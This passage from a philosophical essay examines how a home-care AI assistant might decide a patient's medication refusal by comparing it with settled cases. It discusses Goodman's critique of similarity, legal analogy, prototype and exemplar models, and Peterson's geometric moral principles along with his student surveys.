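So far the verdict on X has depended on the weights, the scale, the formula, the wording and even the direction of comparison. This would not have surprised the philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", from the early 1970s, contains the best-known attack on the idea of similarity. Goodman asks what it could mean for two things to be similar (Goodman, 2020, the French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*).

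Any two things share at least one property, and no two things share all their properties, so neither condition separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. Goodman argues that counting shared properties can't show which pairs are more similar either if every class of things counts as a property, because every pair then shares the same number. In a world of *n* things, any two have $2^{n-2}$ classes in common. If the world contained only the five cases in the medication example, X would share exactly eight properties with each of A, B, C and D.

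Goodman agrees that counting only the important properties is more sensible than counting them all, but importance changes with the circumstances and with who is comparing. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses, the first two holding a colourless liquid and the third a red one. The first two look more alike, but a thirsty person who learns that the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with vegetable dye will group the first with the third.

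Goodman adds that naming the relevant respect makes the claim of similarity redundant. Once someone has said that two suitcases have the same destination, calling them similar in that way adds nothing. For the assistant, this means that "X is like C" is either incomplete or a roundabout way of stating which facts the two cases share.

Medin and colleagues take this objection seriously but think psychologists can answer it. They argue that comparison itself helps determine which respects are relevant, and does so systematically. People judge a raccoon and a snake much more similar when someone mentions pets, and physics experts group problems by underlying principles while novices group them by surface features. If these changes are predictable, similarity is flexible without being empty. This is a good defence of similarity as a concept in psychology, but it is less useful for machine ethics,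 because people can agree predictably on a respect that is morally irrelevant, such as a patient's accent.

### Alexander and Sherwin: the principle does the work

The legal scholar Larry Alexander raised a related problem for courts in *Bad Beginnings* (1996). He argued that a judge can justify a decision only by showing that it follows from sound moral principles or from an authoritative rule, not by showing that it resembles earlier cases. A Toyota doing 65 miles per hour is like an Acura doing 65 and unlike a Honda doing 50, but only because the speed limit is 55. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* describes the general challenge as a demand for a metric that separates important similarities from unimportant ones.

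Alexander sees no reason for a judge to reason by analogy from earlier decisions, even if all of them were morally right, when the judge could work out directly what morality requires. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Alexander and Sherwin (2004) accordingly prefer that courts follow the rules earlier courts laid down, rather than reason from the results of earlier cases or from principles supposedly contained in them. They admit that such a system seems resistant to change.

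The argument poses a dilemma for the assistant's designer. If the designer knows which principle makes X relevantly like C, the assistant could apply that principle and ignore C. If not, the fact that C is the nearest case doesn't justify anything.

The first half of the dilemma seems right to me, but the second half is too quick. Alexander accepts that a person working out what is right can treat other people's verdicts as evidence, but he rejects the idea that nobody may revise them. So a designer who is unsure of the principle could still use a case base as evidence of what thoughtful people think, provided that someone can correct the cases. But the designer can't cite the distance to C as the reason respecting the refusal is right.

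### Sunstein: agreement without a full theory

In *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) breaks legal analogy into five steps. An earlier case has certain characteristics, and the new case shares some of them. The law treated the earlier case in a certain way. Some principle explains that treatment, and the judge may announce, create or discover it while thinking about both cases. The new case falls under the same principle, so it should get the same treatment. Sunstein says that finding the principle is the crucial and most difficult step.

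Sunstein thus largely concedes that analogy needs a principle, but he argues that the principle can be modest. Alexander illustrates this view with a brooch found in a window frame of a requisitioned house. Earlier courts had given banknotes found on a shop floor to the finder, but gold rings found at the bottom of a pool to the landowner. People can agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes without agreeing on a theory of justice. Sunstein calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements".

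This would explain how the members of the US research commission could agree on cases but not on reasons, and Caputo draws on it in discussing how to use cases to align AI systems. It works less well as a reply to Goodman, because the modest principle still determines which similarities are relevant. It also depends on people agreeing about the new case, and in X they may not.

### Brewer: analogy as the discovery of a rule

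Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, describes the role of cases more specifically. A judge who doesn't know which rule applies looks at the earlier cases and proposes a rule that would sort them correctly, which Brewer calls an analogy-warranting rule. The judge then checks whether the rule has a good rationale, adjusts the rule or the rationale if they conflict, and applies the resulting rule to the new case.

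Brewer uses *Mills v. Wyman* to illustrate the reverse process, in which a judge distinguishes earlier cases. A stranger had cared for a man's dying son, and the father afterwards promised to pay the stranger's expenses but then refused. Some earlier judges had said that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable. Chief Judge Parker noticed that those cases all involved an earlier, legally binding debt that the law had since cancelled, for example through bankruptcy. He therefore narrowed the rule to require such a debt. The father had never owed one, so he did not have to pay.

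Brewer admits that thinking of a rule takes some imagination, but the judge's choice is limited because the rule must produce the right results and have a plausible justification. This seems to me the best answer to Alexander on whether cases contribute anything to the reasoning. Cases help judges find rules that nobody had thought of and notice when a rule is too broad. Still, once the judge has found the rule, it determines the outcome.

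It may also leave too many candidates. The threshold rule and the utility score from the medication example both fit A to D, and both have respectable rationales. The threshold rule protects patients from serious harm, while the utility score balances harm against their right to decide. Brewer accepts that reasonable people can satisfy his conditions and still disagree. He is right that this differs from having no constraints, but the assistant must still decide what to do about X.

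Sherwin (1999) argues on more practical grounds, in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, that analogy gives judges a lot of data, draws on the work of many judges over time, and keeps legal change gradual. These advantages don't depend on analogy having any special rational force. A case base that many people build and review could have some of them, though four cases from one designer would not.

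### Learning what matters from the verdicts

Another reply is that a machine can learn the relevant respects, so nobody needs to state them in advance. Medin and colleagues note that animals and people learn to attend to informative dimensions and ignore the rest. A designer could likewise ask people to rate the similarity of pairs of moral cases, as some surveys have done, or fit the weights to the settled verdicts.

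In the medication example, the second method means hiding the verdict in each settled case in turn, predicting it from the nearest of the other three, and keeping only the weights that predict all four correctly. With the weight on harm fixed at 1, any weight on understanding below 24/7, or about 3.43, passes the test. Above that, A is no longer the closest case to D, and the prediction for D is wrong. The verdict on X changes when the weight on understanding is 5/3, well inside the range that passes, so the four cases can't settle X.

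One more verdict would narrow the range of weights a great deal, which is a point in favour of learning. If a reviewer decided that the assistant should notify in X, and the designer reran the test with all five cases, only weights above 5/3 would pass. If the reviewer chose "respect", the weight would have to be below 8/15 (about 0.53), because otherwise D would be closer to X than to A and the prediction for D would be wrong.

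The direction of the change is a problem, though. A reviewer might say "respect" because the patient understands her decision, and the assistant would learn to give understanding about half the weight of harm, or less. That weight would fit all five cases, but anyone who took it as a measure of the reviewer's concerns would conclude that the reviewer cared less about understanding than about harm, when the reverse is true. And if the reviewer's verdict depends on something the assistant never records, such as the sickness the tablets cause, the assistant will attribute the verdict to harm or understanding instead.

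## Prototypes and remembered examples

When the home-care assistant follows only the settled case nearest to X, it ignores the other three verdicts. Psychologists who study how people categorize things have developed two ways of using all the cases. In a prototype model, a person compares a new item with the centre of each category. In an exemplar model, they compare it with every member they remember.

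### From definitions to typical members

People readily say that a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio is. This conflicts with what psychologists and philosophers long assumed, that a category is defined by a short list of features that all its members have and nothing else has. If that were so, every member would belong to the category equally.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated where such judgements come from. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, drawn from twenty members of each of six everyday categories, including fruit, vehicles and weapons. Each attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it. Rosch and Mervis called the sum of an item's attribute scores its family resemblance, after Wittgenstein's suggestion that the things a word refers to may overlap in many ways without all sharing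 any one feature.

In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all twenty members, and in the other two none did. Even a shared attribute might not define the category, since "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread. But the totals closely matched other people's ratings of how typical each item was, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis think people feel sure that a definition exists because the typical members come to mind first, and those do have a lot in common.

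These findings don't show that people store an average for each category, because someone who remembered only individual chairs and radios could give the same ratings. *Principles of Categorization* distinguishes the fact that some members seem more typical from claims about how the mind stores and learns categories, for which Rosch saw little evidence.

### Comparing X with an average and with every case

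The simplest prototype is an average. In the medication example, the two "notify" cases average 8.5 for harm and 4 for understanding, and the two "respect" cases average 3 and 8.5. The squared distance from X is 15.25 to the first average (2.5² + 3²) and 11.25 to the second (3² + 1.5²), so the assistant respects the refusal.

For the exemplar model, Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), used a formula that developed from earlier work by Medin and Schaffer. The similarity between X and a stored case *j* falls exponentially with the distance $d_{Xj}$ between them:

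$$s_{Xj} = e^{-c\,d_{Xj}}$$

The number *c* is the sensitivity, which controls how fast similarity fades. At a sensitivity of 1, each extra unit of distance removes about 63% of the remaining similarity. The probability of a verdict is its share of the total:

$$P(\text{respect}\mid X) = \frac{s_{XB}+s_{XC}}{s_{XA}+s_{XB}+s_{XC}+s_{XD}}$$

| Settled case | Verdict | Distance from X | Similarity to X |
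|---|---|---|---|
| C | respect | 2.83 | 0.0591 |
| D | notify | 3.16 | 0.0423 |
| B | respect | 4.12 | 0.0162 |
| A | notify | 5.39 | 0.0046 |

The "respect" cases add up to 0.0753 and the "notify" cases to 0.0469, so the probability of "respect" is 0.0753 / 0.1222, or about 0.62. With a sensitivity of 0.1, all four cases count almost equally and the probability falls to 0.52. With a sensitivity of 2, it is 0.67, and at very high values only the nearest case, C, has any influence. Nosofsky prefers city-block distance for features that people can easily consider separately, as harm and understanding probably are. With that measure and a sensitivity of 1, the probability is 0.57.

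Both models give the same verdict as the nearest-case method here, but they respond differently when the weights change. Doubling the weight on understanding made D the nearest case and changed that method's verdict to "notify". In the exemplar model, the probability of "respect" falls only to 0.55, because B and C together still outweigh D. In the prototype model, the same change favors "respect" more strongly, because X's understanding score of 7 is much closer to the "respect" average of 8.5 than to the "notify" average of 4. To get "notify" from the prototype model, the designer would have to lower the weight on understanding below about 0.41.

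### How remembered examples can imitate an average

Some experiments seemed to show that people must store prototypes. In one, Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1977) taught people to assign descriptions of individuals to two clubs by age, education and marital status. The most characteristic description of each club never appeared in training. Afterwards, participants classified those two descriptions more confidently than any others from the same club. But they were most confident of having seen certain descriptions that had appeared often. Other researchers concluded that people had learned both the individual examples and something more abstract.

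Nosofsky reproduced both results with a model that used only stored examples and one adjustable number. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.95 with the classification ratings and 0.94 with the recognition ratings. It predicted that people would put an unseen prototype in the right club with probability 0.865, compared with 0.78 for the descriptions they had seen often. As Nosofsky and Johansen explain, a prototype can be fairly similar to many members of its category, while a particular training example may be highly similar only to itself. The prototype therefore gets a large share of its similarity from the right club, although its total similarity to everything in memory is lower.

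Nosofsky also reanalysed an experiment by Omohundro (1981), in which 18 people learned to sort dot patterns into three groups. A week later, they had to pick out an old pattern shown with two new ones that differed from it equally. When they chose wrongly, they usually chose the new pattern closer to the group's prototype. The exemplar model predicted these choices closely, even though they look like evidence of a stored average. But for tests given straight after training, it needed an extra assumption about how people retrieve memories. Exemplar theorists also allow attention and sensitivity to change with the task, which makes their account flexible but harder to refute.

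### The claim that moral knowledge consists of prototypes

In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a friend who lent out his weapons while sane and wants them back after losing his mind. Nobody thinks justice requires returning them, so the definition fails.

In *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation* (2012, first published in 1993), Stich argues that this method makes most sense if people already have a definition in mind and unconsciously use it to judge the examples. Rosch's evidence suggests that they may not. If so, philosophers may have been looking for something that doesn't exist, which would help explain their lack of success. Stich calls the argument a first attempt and the evidence unsettled. He also notes that moral teachers prefer parables, fables and biographies to definitions, and suggests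 that people may store moral knowledge as examples. That is possible, but a teacher can also use a fable to convey a rule, and many fables end by stating one.

The philosopher Paul Churchland makes a stronger claim in *Rules* (2015), that moral knowledge is a skill stored in the strengths of the connections between brain cells. Experience adjusts these connections until a person has a large stock of prototype situations, which they use to understand a new situation by fitting it to one of them. A pupil who sees Johnny taking a banana from the bag next to Michael immediately takes this for a theft, and expects Michael to be upset and a quarrel to follow. But if Michael stole the banana from Johnny earlier, the pupil has chosen the wrong prototype, and scolding Johnny would treat him unfairly a second time.

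Much of Churchland's evidence concerns people and animals who manage without stated rules. Chimpanzees and wolves maintain a social order without language. A relative of his lost all language in a stroke but could still comfort children and share out pastries fairly. A congressman who defended displaying the Ten Commandments in a courthouse could name only three of them. These examples make it hard to believe that good behaviour depends on consciously consulting a list of rules. They don't show that rules are unnecessary for learning to behave well, since the relative had spent decades talking about right and wrong before her stroke.

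Churchland also explains moral conflict as a contest between prototypes. In disputes about abortion, he says, the main question is whether an early fetus is more like an innocent person or a cluster of cells. Casuists had the same difficulty with anencephalic infants, and describing the disagreement better doesn't resolve it. Churchland says he isn't trying to derive moral rules from facts about the brain.

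Mark Johnson argues in *Moral Imagination* (1993) that moral concepts have prototypes, which people extend to unusual cases through imagination and metaphor.

### Clark's defence of language and stated rules

In *Word and Action* (2000), Clark agrees that people know more about morality than they can put into maxims. But he objects to Churchland's description of the rules people can state as a "pale and partial reflection" of moral character. He thinks words serve purposes that prototypes alone cannot.

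Clark argues that a system learning from examples easily finds superficial patterns but can miss deeper ones, which a label can make easier to notice. For example, the poker hands 9-10-J-Q-K and 10-J-Q-K-A differ card by card, but both are a "straight". In an experiment Clark describes, chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects. They could then recognise that two cups and two shoes show the same relation, which chimpanzees without the token training couldn't learn to do. Clark suggests that words such as "promise" and "duty" similarly help people notice moral patterns. This is plausible, although the experiment didn't test moral judgement.

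Clark also points out that people often have to reach moral decisions together. They state their needs and reasons, object to each other's proposals, and look for something everyone can accept. A maxim gives them something stable to return to as they argue, and an individual can use it in the same way to criticise their own conduct. In his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), Churchland calls Clark's essay a step forward and accepts that language and institutions extend and improve what the brain does without words.

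This is a serious problem for an assistant that stores only scores and verdicts. It can calculate that X belongs with the "respect" cases, but if the patient's daughter objects, it can show her only a similarity of 0.0753, with no reasons she could dispute. Adding words would help, although they aren't neutral either. In Clark's example, calling the right to refuse life-prolonging treatment a "right to die" makes it easier to use in an argument for assisted suicide.

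### Whether moral concepts have prototypes, exemplars or something else

There is much less evidence on this for moral concepts than for concepts like fruit and furniture. *Autism, Episodic Memory, and Moral Exemplars* argues against the exemplar view, concluding that people don't need exemplars to make moral judgements. To remember working in a soup kitchen as an example of a right action, a person must use episodic memory to recall the event in context, including what people did and felt. Studies have found that some autistic people have difficulty with episodic memory, yet they make sound moral judgements. In one study, researchers put on a magic show for children and questioned them about it several days later. Autistic children recalled less about events they had experienced than other children of their age did.

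The argument depends on a demanding idea of an exemplar. People with weaker episodic memory still have some, and a person can know that a friend's lie was wrong without reliving the day they found out. Nosofsky's formula uses only a case's features and category, which are all the assistant's records contain. So even if the argument is right about people, it gives a designer no reason to avoid exemplar models.

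In *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts*, Park defends a third possibility, that some moral concepts resemble small theories. He draws on moral psychology research about which mental states influence people's moral decisions. Unlike the assistant's two scores, a theory could include causes, such as tablets making a patient sick.

Experiments on moral similarity haven't settled whether people rely on averages or individual memories. In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, Verheyen and Peterson (2020) asked 475 engineering students to compare ten cases in all 45 possible pairs. They wanted to know whether moral principles form regions around prototype cases, so they did not test which of the two the students relied on.

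### Why a typical case need not be a right one

Like Tversky's model of similarity, these models describe people's judgements without justifying them. Rosch and Mervis told people rating typicality to ignore their preferences, since someone may like a Pekinese more than a retriever but still think the retriever is a more typical dog. Typicality doesn't measure moral importance either. Poison ranked below fists in their list of weapons, but poisoning someone is no less serious than punching them.

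Churchland partly avoids this objection by treating moral knowledge as knowledge of how to get on in the social world, which people can improve through experience. But a slaveholder could get on well in a slave society. Clark, following Owen Flanagan, doubts that experience will lead everyone to the same moral views, because there are many ways to live well and people partly create the social world they have to learn about.

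Typicality also depends on how often a case occurs. Nosofsky's full formula multiplies each similarity by how often the person saw that example in training. If the assistant's records contained D twice, the probability of "respect" for X would fall from 0.62 to 0.46, and "notify" would become the more likely verdict. The repetition may be a good reason to expect that kind of case again, but it doesn't make the verdict more correct.

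In Nosofsky's model, 0.62 would be a prediction of how often people choose "respect", not the probability that respecting the refusal is right. An assistant that chose at random with these odds would respect about 62 of 100 identical refusals and call a clinician about the other 38, which breaks the maxim "treat like cases alike". It could always choose the verdict with the higher probability instead, but the designer should keep the number because it shows how evenly the settled cases are divided.

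An average can also hide an unusual but important type of case. Suppose reviewers add a settled case E, in which a dying patient refuses a drug that would only prolong her illness. E has a harm of 10, an understanding of 8 and a verdict of "respect". The "respect" average moves to about (5.3, 8.3), which doesn't resemble any of the three patients behind it. E's squared distance is 21.9 to this new average but 18.25 to the "notify" average, so the prototype model gives the wrong verdict on E, even though E helped to form the "respect" average. X's squared distance to the "respect" average falls from 11.25 to about 2.2, so X now looks like a very typical "respect" case, although no settled case is closer to it than before.

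The exemplar model handles E better. It stores E, which matches itself exactly, so the probability of "respect" for E is about 0.90. Adding E raises the probability for X only from 0.62 to 0.66. The disadvantage is that the model would preserve a mistaken verdict on E just as fully, whereas an average of many cases would dilute it.

A designer can also keep prototypes but give "respect" two centres, one for lucid patients refusing minor medicines and one for dying patients refusing to prolong their illness. This corrects the verdict on E, but someone has to decide when a group of cases deserves its own centre. With too few centres, the assistant overrides patients like E. With a centre for every case, the designer is storing exemplars again, and a single bad verdict can decide what happens to the next similar patient.

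## Conceptual spaces: moral principles as regions

A prototype marks the centre of a category, but a designer also needs to know where the category ends. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors addressed this in two books (2000 and 2014) with a theory that treats concepts as regions of a space in which distance represents dissimilarity. Gärdenfors didn't discuss ethics, but the philosopher Martin Peterson has used the theory to argue that moral principles are regions too.

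### Concepts as convex regions

A conceptual space is made up of quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight, pitch or hue, along which things can be alike or different. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, as hue, saturation and brightness do for colour. *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) gives one formal version of the theory, in which distance within a domain is measured in a straight line and the distances from different domains are added together.

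It seems natural to treat harm and understanding as separate domains. If they are, the measure is again city-block distance, and C and D tie. Peterson uses straight-line distance, while admitting that the choice isn't self-evident. The calculations below also use it.

Gärdenfors's central claim is that concepts should be convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If two shades are blue, for example, any shade between them should also be blue. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) mentions two of his reasons, evidence about how people divide up colours and the relative ease of learning convex regions, but we can't learn much about moral concepts from either.

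Prototypes provide a simple way to draw such regions. Assigning every point to its nearest prototype divides the space into cells with one prototype in each, called a Voronoi tessellation. With straight-line distance, the cells are always convex. Dividing the space this way could explain how children learn concepts quickly without memorising definitions. In an example from Verheyen and Peterson, a child counts a penguin as a bird because it is more like a crow than like a typical fish.

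### The boundary between C and D

In the medication example, the boundary between the cells of C and D contains the points equally far from both. With *h* for harm and *u* for understanding, these points satisfy

$$(h-4)^2+(u-9)^2=(h-9)^2+(u-6)^2$$

The squares of *h* and *u* cancel when we multiply this out, leaving a straight line:

$$10h-6u=20$$

Cases with a total below 20 are closer to C, and those above 20 are closer to D. X's total is 10 × 6 − 6 × 7 = 18, so X falls just inside C's cell and the assistant respects the refusal.

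A and B each have their own cell, and joining the two "notify" cells produces a region that isn't convex. Suppose one patient scores 1 for harm and 0 for understanding, and another scores 8 and 9.8. The first is nearest to A and the second to D, so the assistant notifies a clinician about both. X lies on the straight line between these two patients, but the assistant respects the refusal in X. A designer who wants each verdict to cover a convex region therefore needs a single prototype for each verdict, which gave the wrong verdict in case E.

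### Peterson's five principles

Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology* (2017) applies this geometry to principles instead of verdicts. Each point in the space is a case in which someone must make a moral choice, and cases that people judge morally similar lie close together. Peterson argues that five principles are enough to analyse the ethical issues that technology raises.

| Principle | A use of technology is right only if |
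|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | its benefits exceed its costs by more than those of any alternative, counting everyone affected |
| Precautionary | people take reasonable precautions against threats that are uncertain but not negligible |
| Sustainability | it causes no significant long-term loss of natural, social or economic resources |
| Autonomy | it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people affected |
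| Fairness | it does not lead to unfair inequalities among the people affected |

Lokhorst (2018), in a review titled *Martin Peterson*, quotes the procedure from the book. The user starts with paradigm cases and identifies the principle that best explains the verdict in each. The user then compares all the cases, including the doubtful ones, for similarity and draws a Voronoi tessellation around the paradigms. A new case falls under the principle of its nearest paradigm.

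Beauchamp's principle-based approach to medical ethics requires people to weigh several principles against each other. Peterson thinks this weighing is too vague to be much use in practice. In his view, one principle should ideally decide each case, and the others should have no weight.

### Two ways to find a paradigm case

Peterson locates a paradigm in two ways. The *ex ante* method is to choose a clear case before the analysis begins. The *ex post* method is to start with several cases to which people confidently apply a principle, and put the paradigm at the average position of those cases.

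We can apply both methods to the medication example, using the two verdicts in place of principles. In the *ex ante* method, the designer chooses A and B as paradigms, and the boundary is the line on which harm equals understanding, the same line that the utility score produced. In the *ex post* method, the designer averages the cases, and the boundary is 11*h* − 9*u* = 7. Both methods give "respect" for X. But if a patient scores 10 for understanding and the expected harm is 9, the assistant respects the refusal under the *ex ante* method and notifies a clinician under the *ex post* one.

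Peterson's *Moralens geometri* ("The geometry of morality", 2017) uses a survey of 583 students at Texas A&M University as evidence that some cases are paradigms. Of these students, 89.5% applied the precautionary principle to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which went ahead despite an engineer's warnings and killed the crew.

Other supposed paradigms did worse. Shea (2019), in another review of *The Ethics of Technology*, notes that only 41% of the professional philosophers Peterson surveyed applied the sustainability principle to a case about climate change, although Peterson treats the case as an *ex ante* paradigm for that principle. Peterson suggests that this may be partly because many of them were Americans, who tend to be sceptical about climate change. Shea finds this hard to believe of philosophers. The respondents may have thought that climate change is also about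 fairness or precaution, in which case it isn't a clear example of any one principle.

Peterson also used the 583 students' answers to test the *ex post* method. Nearly every case fell in the region of the principle that most students chose for it. The exceptions were two precautionary cases that fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness. This is weaker support than it seems, because Peterson had calculated the centres of the regions from the same students' choices. Cases that help determine a centre will usually end up near it, though case E shows that this isn't guaranteed.

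### From a principle to a verdict

The map shows which principle applies, but someone still has to apply it to get a verdict. Suppose C is a paradigm for autonomy and D is a paradigm for precaution. X is closer to C, so the autonomy principle applies. The assistant then has to work out whether calling a clinician would reduce the patient's independence, which X's position on the map doesn't settle. It might if the clinician is likely to press her into taking the tablets, but probably not if the clinician would only suggest an alternative that doesn't make her sick.

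Each principle also gives only a necessary condition for an action to be right ("only if"), so an action that fails the test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. If respecting the refusal and calling the clinician both pass, the autonomy principle doesn't determine which is right.

Giving one principle all the weight also makes the boundary matter a great deal. At a harm score of 6, X falls under autonomy alone, but at 6.3 it would fall under precaution alone, and the patient's right to decide would have no independent weight. In reply to a similar worry, Verheyen and Peterson say that people have already balanced the competing considerations when they judge how similar two cases are. If so, the difficult moral reasoning happens inside the similarity ratings, where nobody can inspect it.

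Peterson softens the boundaries by allowing a principle to have several paradigms. Verheyen and Peterson draw a separate map for each combination of paradigms, using one paradigm per principle. The share of maps that place a case under a principle roughly measures how far the principle applies to that case. In the medication example, pairing each of the two "notify" cases with each of the two "respect" cases makes four maps. X falls on the "respect" side in three of them and on the "notify" side in the one that pairs D with B, so "respect" applies to X to a degree of 0.75.

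Peterson concludes that where regions overlap, an action can be partly right and partly wrong. The agent may then choose at random, as long as each of the conflicting principles "gets its due". Shrader-Frechette (2017), also reviewing *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that a clash of principles does not by itself make every option partly wrong. An oil company may appeal to costs and benefits while climate scientists appeal to fairness and precaution, but it doesn't follow that acting on climate change is partly wrong. The objection seems right, since one side may be applying its principle badly.

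### Handing the comparisons to machines

Peterson's book suggests that computers could eventually make the similarity comparisons, so people would not have to compare every new case themselves. Peterson has since recommended the geometric method for aligning autonomous systems with human values, partly because designers could use it without first specifying a utility function. They would instead supply paradigm cases and similarity judgements, and the system would find the principle that governs each new situation.

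Shea doubts that the method is ready for this. Shea finds that the weighing of competing considerations reappears in Peterson's own discussions of the principles, in forms such as disagreements about which paradigm is closest and changes in what a principle's key terms mean. Fairness, for example, means different things in different parts of Peterson's moral space. A program would need an explicit way to handle each of these, and the geometry doesn't provide one.

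### The survey of engineering students

The method also depends on people giving similarity judgements that fit together into a map. Verheyen and Peterson tested this with the 475 engineering students mentioned earlier, all taking a compulsory ethics course at Texas A&M. They discarded the answers of 83 students who failed an attention check, hadn't understood the instructions or admitted to not trying hard enough, leaving 392 students.

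Each student read ten cases of about 100 to 200 words, two for each principle. The two cases for each principle had little in common on the surface. For autonomy, one was about internet censorship in China and the other about a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking. The students rated the moral similarity of every pair of cases on a seven-point scale and were told to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities. They also chose which of the five principles, if any, should apply to each case. In Survey A, 173 students chose the principles first. In Survey B, 219 students rated similarity before seeing the principles.

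Verheyen and Peterson averaged the ratings and used multidimensional scaling to turn them into a map. This technique places the cases so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible, much as someone could reconstruct a map of a country from a table of distances between its cities. The remaining mismatch is called stress, and lower values are better.

In two dimensions the stress was 0.155 for Survey A and 0.167 for Survey B, compared with an average of 0.235 for random data. In three dimensions it was 0.088 for both surveys, compared with 0.140. All four values were below the cut-off for distinguishing real structure from chance, though the three-dimensional values were only just below their cut-off of 0.092. The maps also passed a stricter test, in which the students' real ratings fitted better than the same ratings shuffled among the pairs.

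The two cases for each principle were close together in both surveys, so seeing the principles first made no obvious difference. But autonomy and fairness overlapped in two dimensions and separated only when a third was added. Verheyen and Peterson accept that someone could take the overlap as a reason to use four principles instead of five.

The students' choices of principle varied more from case to case:

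| Case | Intended principle | Chose it, Survey A | Chose it, Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety improvements | cost-benefit | 58% | 68% |
| Cost of carbon emissions | cost-benefit | 46% | 55% |
| Challenger launch | precautionary | 86% | 82% |
| Suspected carcinogen | precautionary | 86% | 79% |
| Florida water project | sustainability | 75% | 76% |
| Biofuels | sustainability | 73% | 76% |
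| Internet censorship in China | autonomy | 83% | 81% |
| Fracking in Denton | autonomy | 69% | 78% |
| Rural broadband | fairness | 65% | 66% |
| SpaceX launchpad | fairness | 62% | 59% |

The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case. But about a third of the students in Survey A applied the sustainability principle to the cost of carbon emissions, and between 17% and 23% of respondents in the two surveys applied the autonomy principle to the launchpad.

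### Why reliable averages can hide disagreement

Verheyen and Peterson report a reliability of 0.99 for the average ratings in both surveys, and 0.97 when they used only half the students. A reliability close to 1 means that another group of similar students would produce almost the same averages. Reliability can be this high even when individual students agree only weakly, and the average correlation between two students' ratings was only 0.29 in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B.

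These figures are compatible because averaging cancels out individual differences. If the average correlation between two raters is $\bar r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* raters:

$$R=\frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

With 173 students and a correlation of 0.29, the reliability is 50.17 / 50.88, or about 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.05, which is hardly any agreement, would give a reliability of 0.98 with a thousand raters. So the high reliability mostly reflects the number of students.

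Disagreement shows up in other results too. Only 9% of the students matched all ten cases to the intended principles. Agreement about the principles was 0.44 in Survey A and 0.47 in Survey B, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Students who more often chose unintended principles also tended to fit the shared map less well.

A designer would need ratings from many people to build a reliable map. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, between 30% and 50% of the resulting maps failed at least one of their tests, depending on the survey and the number of dimensions. With samples of 80, the failure rate was between 1% and 14%. An assistant can't consult 80 people while a patient waits, so it would have to predict their ratings.

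The structure of the map is also mostly local. Choosing one case for each principle gives 32 possible sets of five, and the large majority failed the shuffling test. The survey mainly found that the paired cases resemble each other. It provides much less evidence about the distances between different principles, which determine how a case like X, falling between two paradigms, is classified.

### Similar in what respect?

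Shrader-Frechette's main objection to Peterson is a version of Goodman's. Peterson asks people how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect to compare them. One person may consider catastrophic consequences and another fairness, so an average of their answers mixes different concepts. Lokhorst agrees that the task is underspecified and lists well over a hundred virtues, such as acceptance and zeal, that people might have in mind.

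Peterson answers that people may not be able to compare cases accurately along dimensions that a researcher chooses for them, so it is better to collect overall judgements and then look for the dimensions that explain them. Peterson tentatively interprets the dimensions of the earlier maps as roughly freedom, uncertainty and time, though Shea wanted more argument for this.

The 2020 data address part of the objection. If the students had all used unrelated ideas of similarity, averaging their judgments would not have produced the same map in two separate groups. Verheyen and Peterson also estimated how much weight each student gave to each dimension of the shared map. A student whose ideas were unrelated to the map would have weights near zero, and no student did.

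However, students who share a map can still weight its dimensions differently, and X shows that changing a weight can be enough to make a different case the nearest. The low correlations between students suggest that such differences may be common. So the data show that the average measures something, but Shrader-Frechette could reasonably reply that the average may not represent any particular student's view of moral similarity.

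She also complains that Peterson's short case descriptions leave out most of the morally relevant facts and steer people towards one principle. The climate case in Peterson's earlier surveys, for instance, mentioned the growth in emissions but not that poorer countries had caused the least and would suffer the most. She thinks more people might have chosen fairness if the case had included those facts.

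The later survey is open to the same complaint. The final question in its summary of the fracking case is whether it was right to restrict the "independence, self-governance and freedom" of property owners, and the definition of the autonomy principle contains the same three terms. Students could have matched the words without much moral thought. Such matching can't explain the ratings in Survey B, where students compared the cases before they saw the principles. But the questions in both autonomy cases are about restrictions on freedom, so shared wording could have made the cases seem more alike.

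Lokhorst also asks why there should be exactly five principles, and why these five. Four or six would divide the space just as neatly. Only 3% to 4% of the students' choices were "none of the principles listed here", but this is weak evidence that five are enough, because Verheyen and Peterson had selected the cases to fit those principles. A better test could use cases chosen by people who had never heard of the five.

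As with the US research commission, agreement among the students wouldn't show that their judgements were right. Verheyen and Peterson say that they are describing moral opinions and that nobody can derive what people ought to do from these opinions alone. To use the map for real decisions, a designer must also assume that people's similarity judgements are reasonably accurate, which the survey didn't test.

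### Do machines have a similar map?

If machines are to make the comparisons, their judgments of moral similarity have to resemble people's. Two later studies are relevant, although neither tested Peterson's five principles.

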